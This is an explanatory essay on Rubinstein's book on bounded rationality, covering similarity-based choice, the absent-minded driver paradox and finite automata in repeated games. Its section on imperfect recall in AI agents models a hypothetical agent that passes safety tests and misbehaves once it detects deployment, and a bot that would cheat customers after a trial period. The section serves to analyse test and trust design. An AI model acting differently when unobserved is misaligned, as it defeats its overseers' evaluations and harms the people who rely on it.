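# Rubinstein's "Modeling Bounded Rationality": formal models of choice, memory and complexity

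## What the book models, and a first case: choosing by similarity

Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) is a book of formal models in economic theory. Each model includes the process by which an agent, such as a consumer or a player in a game, reaches a decision. The book grew out of notes that Rubinstein, an economist at Tel Aviv University, developed over eight years of teaching and presented as the Zeuthen Lectures in Copenhagen in December 1996. The early chapters mostly concern a single decision maker, who may simplify a choice, draw faulty inferences or forget something. The later chapters cover games, where players may, for instance, have to use simple machines to carry out their strategies. MIT Press allows Rubinstein to post the full text free on the book's web page.

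Economists use "bounded rationality" in many ways, sometimes just to mean that a model is incomplete. Rubinstein reserves the term for models that specify the procedure an agent uses to decide. These agents deliberate, so the book leaves out evolutionary models, whose agents merely respond to a changing environment. The book emphasizes tools over conclusions about the economy, and Rubinstein writes that their usefulness is "still far from being established." Limits on memory and computation matter especially for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about, because its resources are finite and others may inspect or copy it.

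In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The standard example of a game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

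| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would earn more if both cooperated.

### The rational man and the consistency condition

The agent of standard economics, whom Rubinstein calls the "rational man," knows all the options, ranks them completely and always picks the best. This agent never miscalculates, and the wording of the options doesn't affect the choice. The ranking also stays the same whatever else is on offer, so if tea ranks above coffee on one menu, it does on every menu that has both.

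Few economists believe that people are like this. They traditionally defend the assumption by arguing that economics only needs to describe behavior, so it is enough if people choose *as if* they were maximizing a ranking. The consistency condition makes that defense precise. If an agent picks an option from a large set and a few of the other options are then removed, the condition requires the agent to pick the same option again.

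An agent who meets this condition for every set of options behaves exactly like a rational man with some ranking. The ranking places *a* above *b* if the agent chooses *a* when only those two are available. The condition rules out cycles. Suppose the agent chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*. From all three, the agent cannot choose *b*, because removing *c* would then leave *b* chosen over *a*. Nor can the agent choose *c*, because removing *a* would leave *c* chosen over *b*. The agent must therefore choose *a*, and removing *b* shows that the agent also chooses *a* over *c*.

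Some agents pass this test without ranking or maximizing anything. The classic example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The term comes from Herbert Simon, whose papers of the 1950s pioneered the study of bounded rationality and whose criticism of the book is discussed below. An employer might, for example, read job applications in alphabetical order and hire the first candidate whose test score reaches a required minimum. If other candidates withdraw, the person hired is still the first good-enough name on the list. When nobody reaches the minimum, a fixed rule such as "take the last candidate" keeps the choices consistent.

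The fixed order is essential. Suppose the employer reads lists of three or more candidates from Z to A and shorter lists from A to Z. Adams, Baker and Clark apply, and all are good enough, so the employer hires Clark. If Baker withdraws, the employer hires Adams, although Clark is still available. Rubinstein concludes that the traditional defense has some merit, but that plausible procedures that pass the test are hard to find.

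Simon calls behavior *substantively* rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given constraints, however the agent arrived at it. He calls it *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, whether or not it is the best behavior available. The employer who stops at the first acceptable candidate deliberates sensibly but may miss the best one. The book drops the assumption of substantive rationality and keeps the procedural kind. It specifies a plausible procedure, then examines whether any ranking could explain the resulting choices, and if so, which.

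### Choosing between lotteries by similarity

The first procedure that Rubinstein works out in full starts from the observation that people simplify a choice by canceling whatever looks alike. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects chose between two lotteries. The first gave a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. The second gave a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. Otherwise both paid nothing. About 58% of subjects preferred the first. But when the experimenters listed the same outcomes in finer rows, so that the second lottery was visibly at least as good in every row, all the subjects chose the second. In Rubinstein's reading, people had treated 6% and 7% as the same, and likewise 2% and 3%, so they compared a gain of $30 with a loss of $10.

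More recent work confirms how much the display matters. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found that 68% of participants chose the worse of two gambles when the display hid that it was worse, compared with 18% when the display lined up the outcomes. Training people to see that the two displays were equivalent reduced these choices by only about 11 percentage points.

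To keep such effects out of the model, Rubinstein presents every option as a simple lottery (*x*, *p*), which pays a prize of *x* dollars with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. He wants to explain a puzzle from another experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Most subjects chose (4000, 0.2) over (3000, 0.25), but the vast majority chose the certain $3,000 of (3000, 1) over (4000, 0.8).

Each choice is reasonable by itself, and together they violate expected utility theory, though not the consistency condition. In expected utility theory, an agent attaches a utility *u* to each prize, weights it by its probability and picks the lottery with the highest total. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the certain $3,000 means that *u*(3000) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(4000). Choosing (4000, 0.2) means that 0.2 × *u*(4000) is greater than 0.25 × *u*(3000), and multiplying both sides by four gives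 the opposite inequality. The choices violate the theory's independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, not change which is better. Each low-probability lottery is such a mixture, with a one-in-four chance of playing the corresponding high-probability lottery and a three-in-four chance of nothing.

The similarity procedure has three steps:

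1. If one lottery has both the higher prize and the higher probability, choose it.
2. If the probabilities are similar and the prizes are not, choose the higher prize. If the prizes are similar and the probabilities are not, choose the higher probability.
3. If neither step settles the matter, decide in some other way, which the model leaves open.

"Similar" here means something like "approximately the same." The simplest version is a ratio test, which counts two numbers as similar if the larger is at most some multiple of the smaller, such as 1.3. This kind of similarity is not transitive: $100 is similar to $125, and $125 to $150, but $100 is not similar to $150. Rubinstein also allows other tests that meet a short list of axioms. Each of them becomes a ratio test once you apply a suitable increasing function to the numbers.

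That extra freedom matters because a plain ratio test on probabilities cannot distinguish the two experimental pairs. The ratio is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 in one pair and 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the other, so either both pairs of probabilities are similar or neither is. An exercise in the book shows that anyone who follows the procedure and also maximizes expected utility must be using such a test.

An example that is not in the book rescales each probability with the function g(*p*) = *p*·e^(*p*−1), which makes a given ratio count for more near certainty. Two probabilities are similar if their g-values differ by a factor of at most 1.4, and two prizes are similar if they differ by a factor of at most 1.3. The prizes of $4,000 and $3,000 differ by a factor of about 1.33, so they are not similar. The g-values of 0.25 and 0.2 differ by a factor of about 1.31, so those probabilities are similar, and step 2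 selects the larger prize, as most subjects did. The g-values of 1 and 0.8 differ by a factor of about 1.53, so neither the probabilities nor the prizes are similar, and the choice passes to step 3. Rubinstein suggests that subjects then fall back on another principle, presumably risk aversion, and take the certain $3,000.

### An almost unique preference

Rubinstein proves that choices made by the first two steps are always consistent with maximizing at least one ranking, provided that no positive prize or probability is similar to zero. Without this condition, the two steps could contradict each other. If some positive prize were similar to zero, step 2 could rank a sure prize of zero above a good chance of that prize, while step 1 would rank the same chance above a zero chance of winning, which is the same lottery as the sure zero.

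In the illustration, the utility g(*p*)·*x*^1.28 works (the exact exponent is ln 1.4/ln 1.3, or about 1.2825). The exponent turns a prize ratio of 1.3 into a utility ratio of 1.4, which is also the limit for probabilities. So when only one dimension is similar, the other has the greater effect on utility, as step 2 requires. This utility also reproduces both majority choices, because the prize ratio contributes a factor of about 1.45, which is more than the probability factor of 1.31 in the first pair but less than the 1.53 in the second.

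More surprisingly, the ranking is almost unique. Take (3000, 0.25) again. The largest prize similar to $3,000 is $3,900, and the smallest probability similar to 0.25 is about 0.19, so compare (3000, 0.25) with (3900, 0.19). If the $3,900 rises by a dollar, the prizes are no longer similar but the probabilities still are, so step 2 picks the lottery with the larger prize. If the 0.19 falls slightly instead, the probabilities are no longer similar but the prizes still are, so step 2 picks (3000, 0.25). Any continuous ranking consistent with both choices must rank the two lotteries equally. The same argument applies at other starting points, which leaves little freedom in the ranking.

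The procedure still does not fully determine the ranking. If one ranking that fits the procedure puts lottery L above lottery M, any other must put L above some lottery whose prize and probability are both similar to M's, but not necessarily above M itself. In the illustration, the procedure therefore does not determine the choice between (4000, 0.8) and (3000, 1), although the utility above predicts the majority's choice.

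Rubinstein takes the result as a reason to doubt that such people are optimizers. The first two steps nearly determine the ranking before step 3 is specified. To count as maximizing a preference, a person would need a third step that agrees with that ranking, and a rule of thumb adopted for other reasons may easily fail to. The argument assumes that people judge the similarity of prizes without regard to the probabilities, and vice versa. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who thinks $3,000 and $4,000 are much the same when the chance of winning is tiny, but not when it is large. Rubinstein also offers a more conventional reading, in which the same result explains why an economist might write utility as one function of the probability times another function of the prize.

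### Evidence since the book

Later experiments give more support to the general idea that similarity makes choosing easier than to this particular procedure. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024, last revised October 2026) measure how easy it is to compare two lotteries by dividing their difference in value by a distance. The distance is larger the more differently the lotteries spread their payoffs. They applied this measure to existing data on nearly 10,000 lottery problems and over a million decisions. People who saw the same problem twice switched their answer about 16% of the time for the easiest comparisons and nearly 30% for the hardest.

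In Shubatt and Yang's theory similarity reduces noise, whereas in Rubinstein's procedure it determines which lottery is chosen. The difference shows up in the Kahneman and Tversky pairs. If expected utility measures value, dividing both probabilities by four shrinks the value difference and the distance between the lotteries by the same factor. The two pairs are then equally hard by Shubatt and Yang's measure, and their model predicts the same split of choices in both, so something else must make people switch.

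Pooling choices across people can also make a comparison look harder than it is. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, looks at a snack experiment in which 84% of choices favored KitKat over M&M's and 58% favored M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% favored KitKat over Fruit Snacks. A mixture of people who love chocolate and people who love fruit snacks, each perfectly consistent, would produce the same figures, so they don't show that the last comparison is unusually hard. This objection applies less to repeated choices by the same person, Shubatt and Yang's main measure.

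The switch, which economists call the common ratio effect, is real but far from universal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, count it only when the majority choice flips between the two pairs. By that standard, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In newer data that cover a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the two are equally common, at 10% each. Similarity may partly explain why the choice of prizes and probabilities matters so much. According to *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, experimenters tend to find the effect more often when they use numbers that make the probabilities in the second, scaled-down pair look similar.

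### Simon's objections and Rubinstein's reply

Simon read a preliminary version of the book and found "much to disagree with." Rubinstein printed his objections in the last chapter. Simon complained that, apart from the Tversky and Kahneman experiments, the models rest on armchair observation, whereas his own idea of bounded rationality came from watching Milwaukee's city government draw up its budgets. He also complained that the book ignores decades of research in psychology and artificial intelligence, including computer programs that simulate human problem solving in considerable detail. Finally, he thought the whole exercise missed the point of the original call for change: "At the moment we don't need more models; we need evidence."

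Rubinstein replies that he and Simon want different things from economic theory. Simon wants models that predict behavior or help to give advice. Rubinstein wants to clarify the concepts people use when they think about economic situations, much as a logician studies truth without predicting how people will apply the word. On this view, satisficing deserves study because it sounds like a reasonable ingredient of decision making, even if nobody has shown it to be common. Rubinstein concedes that departures from the rational man should have some basis in observation, because so many are possible. But he thinks it is enough to confirm the basic ingredients, and he finds the detailed programs of artificial intelligence awkward to analyze, however well they imitate people.

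The similarity procedure gives both of them some support. The near-uniqueness result holds even if nobody has ever chosen this way, and no experiment would have revealed it. But only experiments can show whether people choose this way, and with which numbers, and their results have been less clear-cut than the theorem.

Reviewers admired the models but mostly sided with Simon. Friedman (1998), in a review also titled *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, praised the book's clarity but thought Simon had the stronger case. Friedman also noticed that the models of limited agents tend to be more complicated than the standard ones, and wondered how people with such tight limits could cope with them. Rubinstein suggests that the limits apply to everyday routines, which people initially select very carefully. Friedman found it more plausible that routines come from learning or evolution, which the book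 sets aside.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi was blunter in a 1999 review, *O Docta Simplicitas!*, and professed to be "flabbergasted" that somebody could build models so carefully and be so cavalier about whether their basic ideas are true. Shalizi still recommended the book, and singled out the material on limited memory, teams and automata as probably very useful to people who work on robots and artificial agents.

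## The absent-minded driver: deciding without remembering

The similarity procedure concerns a single choice, but Rubinstein's chapter on memory is about an agent who makes several in a row and forgets something along the way. The chapter draws on his work with the economist Michele Piccione.

Game theorists draw such a problem as a tree. At each branching point, either the agent or chance determines what happens next, and each path through the tree is one possible course of events. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts, so the agent's plan must prescribe the same behavior at all of them.

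An agent has *perfect recall* if all the points in each information set share the same past, meaning that the agent passed through the same information sets and took the same actions in the same order. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*. For example, suppose someone chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it without remembering which it was. The payoff is 1 for repeating L, 2 for repeating R, and 0 for a mismatch. The points reached by choosing L and by choosing R are in the same information set, although their pasts differ.

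*Absent-mindedness* is the more severe case in which a single course of events can pass through the same information set more than once, so the agent forgets whether it has already acted. Keeping count of the moves would prevent this. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for instance, excludes absent-mindedness by assuming that players always know how many actions have come before.

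### The best plan

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate absent-mindedness with a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning the trip home. Home is off the second highway exit, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. A driver who takes neither exit ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look identical, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether there was an earlier one.

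Without randomizing, the driver has only two plans. Exiting at every intersection yields 0 and continuing at every intersection yields 1, so the driver should continue and settle for the motel. Getting home would require different actions at two intersections that the driver cannot tell apart.

A coin makes this possible some of the time. If the driver tosses a fair coin at each intersection, the chance of continuing at the first and exiting at the second is 1/4, and the expected payoff rises to 1.25. More generally, a driver who continues with probability *p* at each intersection expects

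4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. To achieve this, the driver must randomize separately at each intersection. A single coin toss in the bar would only select one of the two fixed plans, whose payoffs are 0 and 1, so the expected payoff could not exceed 1.

The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomizing can never beat every fixed plan unless the agent is absent-minded. Without absent-mindedness, each course of events passes through any given information set at most once, so the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probability that the agent chooses there. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so some fixed action does at least as well as randomizing. The driver faces the same choice twice on the way to the motel or home, so the formula for his expected payoff contains *p*² and can peak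 at a probability between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein add the converse that, for any tree with absent-mindedness, some payoffs make randomizing strictly better than every fixed plan.

### Second thoughts at the intersection

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomize, plans to continue, and reaches an intersection. It is equally likely to be the first or the second, because every trip under this plan passes both. Exiting yields 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while continuing yields 1, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. Yet the driver's preferences have not changed since the bar, and reaching an intersection gives no new information, since the driver was certain to reach one. The principle of sticking with the best plan unless information or tastes change therefore conflicts with the principle of maximizing expected payoff at every moment, given one's beliefs.

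Allowing a coin does not remove the conflict. Over 300 trips with *p* = 2/3, the driver arrives at the first intersection 300 times and at the second about 200 times. A driver who counts visits in this way assigns a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. The driver then reconsiders *p* for this intersection and any still ahead. From the first intersection the expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*², and from the second it is 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. The weighted average is

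0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*².

This equals 1.6 at the planned *p* = 2/3 but 1.8 at *p* = 1/3, so the driver now wants to exit much more often than planned.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan *time-consistent* if the agent would never want to change it on such a review. With perfect recall, the time-consistent plans are exactly the optimal ones. For the driver, the only time-consistent plan is *p* = 4/9. A driver with that plan assigns probability 9/13 to being at the first intersection, and re-optimizing with that belief gives 4/9 again. Evaluated before the trip, the plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the driver would get by tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

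### How much can the driver control?

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper together with several responses. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the planning and action stages involve different considerations, but deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection determines the action only there and must take the behavior at the other intersection as given.

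Suppose the driver expects to use *p* = 2/3 at the other intersection. Exiting now yields 4 if this is the second intersection and nothing if it is the first, for an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing yields 1 from the second intersection. From the first, it yields 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, which averages 2. Continuing therefore also averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan.

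Piccione and Rubinstein also work out this approach in their original paper, partly on the basis of discussions with Aumann. They adapt the *multiselves approach*, in which economists treat a person as a team of selves who share goals but each control only one information set, by giving every visit to an information set its own self. They prove that an optimal plan passes this test if the agent can randomize. If the driver cannot randomize, no plan passes. A driver who plans to continue would rather exit now, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1. A driver who plans to exit can infer that this is the first intersection, and would rather continue now and exit at the next.

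Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that decision problems can and should be set up so that no course of events passes through the same information set twice. He replaces the driver with two agents, equally likely to act first, who each take the other's behavior as given. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. But in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to the responses, Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The pair gets home whenever the agent who continues acts first, so their average payoff is 2. No plan open to the driver can achieve that payoff, so Gilboa's game is not quite equivalent to the driver's problem.

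Piccione and Rubinstein also reject the idea that a decision maker must always treat their choices at other moments as fixed. In the password problem, someone who expects to enter L later should choose L now, and someone who believes they chose L earlier should enter L. Repeating L for a payoff of 1 is therefore as stable as repeating R for 2. Rubinstein finds this ridiculous, because a single person can decide to use R both times. Aumann and colleagues answer that an absent-minded driver can coordinate their choices at the two intersections only before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein consider that plausible but see no reason it must always hold. They imagine an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can send an order to fire. Similarly, someone might forget a detailed report but remember its conclusion.

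The answer depends on whether the agent remembers its plan and any changes to it, which the tree does not specify. Switching to *p* = 1/3 is worth 1.8 only if a driver who switches at the first intersection also uses 1/3 at the second. That requires a driver who cannot remember passing an intersection to remember changing the plan there. If the driver repeats the same reasoning at each intersection, 2/3 was never the plan, and the belief of 0.6 was wrong. This favors Aumann and colleagues in the driver's case, but their test cannot replace planning ahead, since both passwords pass it.

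### Which beliefs and which decision rule

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) separates the driver's reasoning into a belief system and a decision theory, both of which are needed to evaluate an action at an intersection. The belief system assigns probabilities to the places where the driver might be. The decision theory specifies what an action here implies for the driver's other visits to the same information set.

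Counting visits, as above, gives a probability of 0.6 for the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider what amounts to counting trips. The driver gives each complete trip the same probability as he did in the bar, and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. With *p* = 2/3, trips that end at the first exit have probability 1/3, all of which goes to the first intersection. The other trips have probability 2/3, half of which goes to each intersection, so the probability of being at the first is 2/3.

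Causal decision theory considers only what the present action causes. Evidential decision theory also treats the action as evidence about what the agent does at the other intersection, even if the agent has already passed it. In Piccione and Rubinstein's review, which lies between the two, the driver's choice covers this intersection and any still ahead. The table shows the stable probability of continuing under each combination.

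| | This intersection only (causal) | This one and any ahead | Both, even one already passed (evidential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Count visits** | 2/3 | 4/9 | about 0.53 |
| **Count trips** | about 0.74 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The best advance plan is stable in two of the six cases, when a causal reasoner counts visits or an evidential reasoner counts trips. The 2023 paper adopts these two combinations because an optimal plan is always stable under both. A comment on Wei Dai's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) explains what goes wrong in the 0.53 case. The driver maximizes the average payoff over visits, but a trip through both intersections involves two visits and yields only one payoff.

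Counting visits is still the right way to price bets offered at every visit. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry imagine a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections, which happens a quarter of the time. A single ticket bought in advance loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys one at every intersection gains $5 per trip on average, because the passenger buys a second ticket only on trips that can still win.

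Dai would skip the question of where the driver is. At each intersection, the driver can remember or recompute the best advance plan and carry it out, as Dai's updateless decision theory recommends. Piccione and Rubinstein also regard commitment to that plan as the right norm, although they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. One possibility they mention is that expected utility doesn't apply in the usual way, because whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on the driver's own action at the first.

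For AI systems and teams, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also favors judging an action by its effect on the payoff expected at the start, even if the agent controls only the present move. The agent then needs no beliefs about where it is at information sets its plan never reaches. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, consider agents whose payoffs fall when they compute more, and who may therefore choose to forget. Under natural assumptions, the standards for judging actions in advance and in the moment then coincide.

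### Imperfect recall in AI agents

Designers can deliberately make an AI agent forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to study such agents. A simulated safety test works only if the agent cannot distinguish it from real use, so it must also forget any earlier tests. Privacy may require a system to delete what it learned about people, such as would-be blood donors it found unsuitable. And a team whose members cannot communicate is equivalent to a single agent who forgets, at each member's turn, what the others saw and did.

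A series of tests resembles a highway with identical exits. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent faces two tests and then deployment, and cannot tell them apart. Misbehaving in a test ends the process with a payoff of 0, misbehaving in deployment gives 10, and behaving well throughout gives 1. If the agent behaves well with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is 10*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which is highest at *p* = 20/27, or about 0.74. So even an agent that would much rather misbehave in deployment does so only about a quarter of the time when it gets there, and it fails one of the tests in 45% of cases. An agent that could count the tests would pass both and then misbehave.

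Forgetting can also make an agent easier to trust. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, describe an investment bot that starts with a free trial and later handles the customer's money. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, cheating might expose it before there is any money to take, so it behaves well and the customer trusts it. With perfect recall, it would behave well during the trial and cheat afterwards, so the customer would refuse to deal with it and both would be worse off.

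*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies the idea to the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An AI agent on secure hardware could inspect the information and credibly forget it if there is no sale. The agent's promise to forget is only as reliable as the hardware, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on such systems.

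#### How hard these problems are

The driver's problem is to maximize the polynomial 4*p* − 3*p*². Larger problems involve polynomials in many probabilities, and finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note that this holds even without absent-mindedness. Fast methods exist when the agent forgets only which action it took at some earlier point, as in the password problem. Gimbert and colleagues extend these methods to some other problems by reordering the actions. They also prove that any problem without absent-mindedness can be rewritten in this easier form, although the new version may be exponentially larger.

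Measuring the value of memory can be even harder. Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. A driver with perfect recall would get 4 instead of 4/3, so the value is 3 when both payoffs come from the best plans. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) look for the largest such ratio under any nonnegative payoffs. A designer can use this maximum to see how much a privacy rule could lower an agent's payoff, even without knowing exactly what the agent will be used for.

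They prove that deciding whether the ratio reaches a given threshold is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even without absent-mindedness. Roughly, a problem in this class is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response. The same question about perfect information, for an agent that already has perfect recall, is only NP-complete. Standard solvers for NP problems often work well in practice, but they do not directly apply to the value of recall.

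Tewolde and colleagues built the first benchmark suite for decisions under imperfect recall and tested several algorithms on 61 problems, some with more than 20 million nodes in the tree. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees an optimal plan if it runs to completion, finished on only 28% of them. The other algorithms searched for plans that pass the causal test, in which no change at a single visit helps. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction that improves the payoff fastest, converged on 72% of the problems and matched the best payoff found on 44%. A version of regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better, converged on 90% and matched the best payoff on about 70%. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, converged on 98% but matched the best payoff on only 61%. Passing the causal test doesn't guarantee a good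 plan, and Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching converge on an arbitrarily bad one.

Some of the benchmark problems resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets its misses. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, had language models play Battleship without a record of their shots. Anthropic's Claude Opus aimed 91% of its shots at cells it had already tried. It averaged 2.8 different cells and 0.4 hits per game, compared with 6.75 hits when it had the record. Without the record, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.5 cells and 2.6 hits.

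Kwon's explanation is that Opus played almost deterministically and kept repeating the same opening, while the noisier model spread its shots by accident. Tossing a coin helps the driver for the same reason. The evidence is weak because there were only eight boards per condition and the two models differ in much more than randomness. A better test would vary the randomness of a single model.

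## Finite automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: paying for complexity

In Rubinstein's chapter on repeated games, players choose how much to keep track of, unlike the absent-minded driver, who has no control over how much he remembers. They prefer to keep track of less because a complicated plan takes longer to carry out, is harder to learn and is more likely to go wrong. Rubinstein assumes a general dislike of complexity instead of modeling each reason separately, and works out which strategies players would still use.

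The players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, measures the players' patience. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now.

### Strategies as machines

Each player carries out a strategy with a *finite automaton*, which Rubinstein also calls a machine. It has four parts:

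- a finite set of states
- an initial state
- an output function, which gives the action to play in each state
- a transition function, which gives the next state, depending on the current state and the other player's action

The "grim" strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever, needs two states. The machine starts in a friendly state, where it plays C, and stays there as long as the other player cooperates. A defection sends it to a punishing state, where it plays D and which it never leaves. Some strategies are too complicated for any finite machine. One example is to cooperate once and defect once, then cooperate once and defect twice, adding a defection each time.

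According to a group of results known as the Folk Theorem, patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the 1 that always defecting would guarantee. For example, they could alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only player 1 defects. Player 1 then averages 3.5 and player 2 averages 1.5, which player 2 accepts because the alternative is endless punishment. The result still holds when players must use finite machines, because a machine can run through such a cycle and keep one extra state for punishment.

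### A small charge for each state

Now suppose that each state in a machine slightly reduces its owner's payoff. The number of states can even be just a tie-breaker, which players consider only when two machines earn the same in the repeated game.

Without the charge for states, two grim machines are in equilibrium. A player who defects gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round, which isn't worth it if δ is above 1/3. With the charge, the pair is no longer an equilibrium. Both machines always cooperate, so neither reaches its punishing state. Either player could switch to a one-state machine that always plays C, earn exactly as much and save a state. Both players therefore want to drop the threat that keeps the other cooperating. The same happens to two tit-for-tat machines, which cooperate first and then copy the other player's last action.

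Players can get around this by using the punishing state. Another two-state machine starts in the punishing state and plays D. Once the other player also defects, it moves to the friendly state and plays C. If the other player defects again, it returns to the punishing state. Two such machines both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Rubinstein interprets the first round as the players showing that they can punish.

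A player who defects during the cooperative phase gets 4 instead of 3, but the other machine then plays D for at least one round. The defector's best response is also to play D, which yields 1 and restores cooperation. Over the two rounds the defector gets 4 + δ instead of 3 + 3δ, which is worse whenever δ is above 1/2. No machine of any size can do better than the two-state machine. A one-state machine does worse, because always cooperating never gets the other machine out of its punishing state, and always defecting yields 1 and 4 in turn. If the charge per state is small compared with these losses, both players keep both states, so the pair is an equilibrium.

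### What every equilibrium looks like

In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) derive properties shared by all equilibria of such games. One is that both machines have the same number of states. Suppose player 1's machine has five states. Player 2 only needs to know which state it is in at any moment, so player 2 can get the highest possible payoff from a five-state machine that moves in step with player 1's. More states wouldn't raise that payoff. Player 2's machine is therefore no larger than player 1's, and by the same argument player 1's is no larger than player 2's. It also follows that neither player sacrifices any payoff for simplicity in equilibrium, so each machine would still be a best reply if players didn't care about the number of states.

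Another property is that each action of one player always goes with the same action of the other. If player 1 cooperates in two rounds, player 2 must take the same action in both. Rubinstein explains why with two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. Counting is hard in a tense airplane, but the second paratrooper can avoid it by watching the first and jumping right afterwards. Likewise, a player who repeats an action while the other player's action changes doesn't need separate states to keep count. The player can stay in one state and leave it when the other player's action changes.

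In one four-round cycle, the players cooperate twice, then only player 2 defects, then only player 1 defects. Player 1 cooperates three times in a row and could count these rounds with three states, but can merge them into a single state and leave it when player 2 defects. The sequence of play stays the same with two fewer states, so the original machines were not in equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, play must therefore stay within {(C, C), (D, D)} or within {(C, D), (D, C)}. This rules out the arrangement with average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5, in which player 1 alternated between C and D while player 2 always cooperated. Within the first set, patient players can still sustain a cycle with any number of cooperative rounds, provided they first display their threats. Within the second, they take turns defecting, which Rubinstein likens to exchanging gifts, and strict alternation gives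 each of them an average of 2. Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity" because most of the payoffs that the Folk Theorem allows disappear even when complexity is used only to break ties.

### How much depends on the modeling choices

The original version of the model, in Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), rules out mutual cooperation. It requires each machine to remain optimal at every stage of the game, not just at the start. The machine that defects in the opening round fails this test because, after that round, neither player expects to use the punishing state again, so both would drop it.

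Under this requirement, every state must keep recurring, so a machine can punish a defection only by jumping to another point in its regular cycle. Suppose two machines alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which gives each player an average of 2. A player who always defects gets 1 and 4 in turn, for an average of 2.5, because the other machine can do nothing worse than play the D that was already coming next. Rubinstein proves that in every cycle containing mutual cooperation, some deviation of this kind raises the deviator's average payoff. Only constant defection and the exchange of gifts remain. The exchange of gifts survives because punishment needs no extra state. A player who doesn't receive a gift when it is due doesn't move on to the state for giving one. Rubinstein compares the result to the way institutions and human abilities decay when people don't use them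 regularly.

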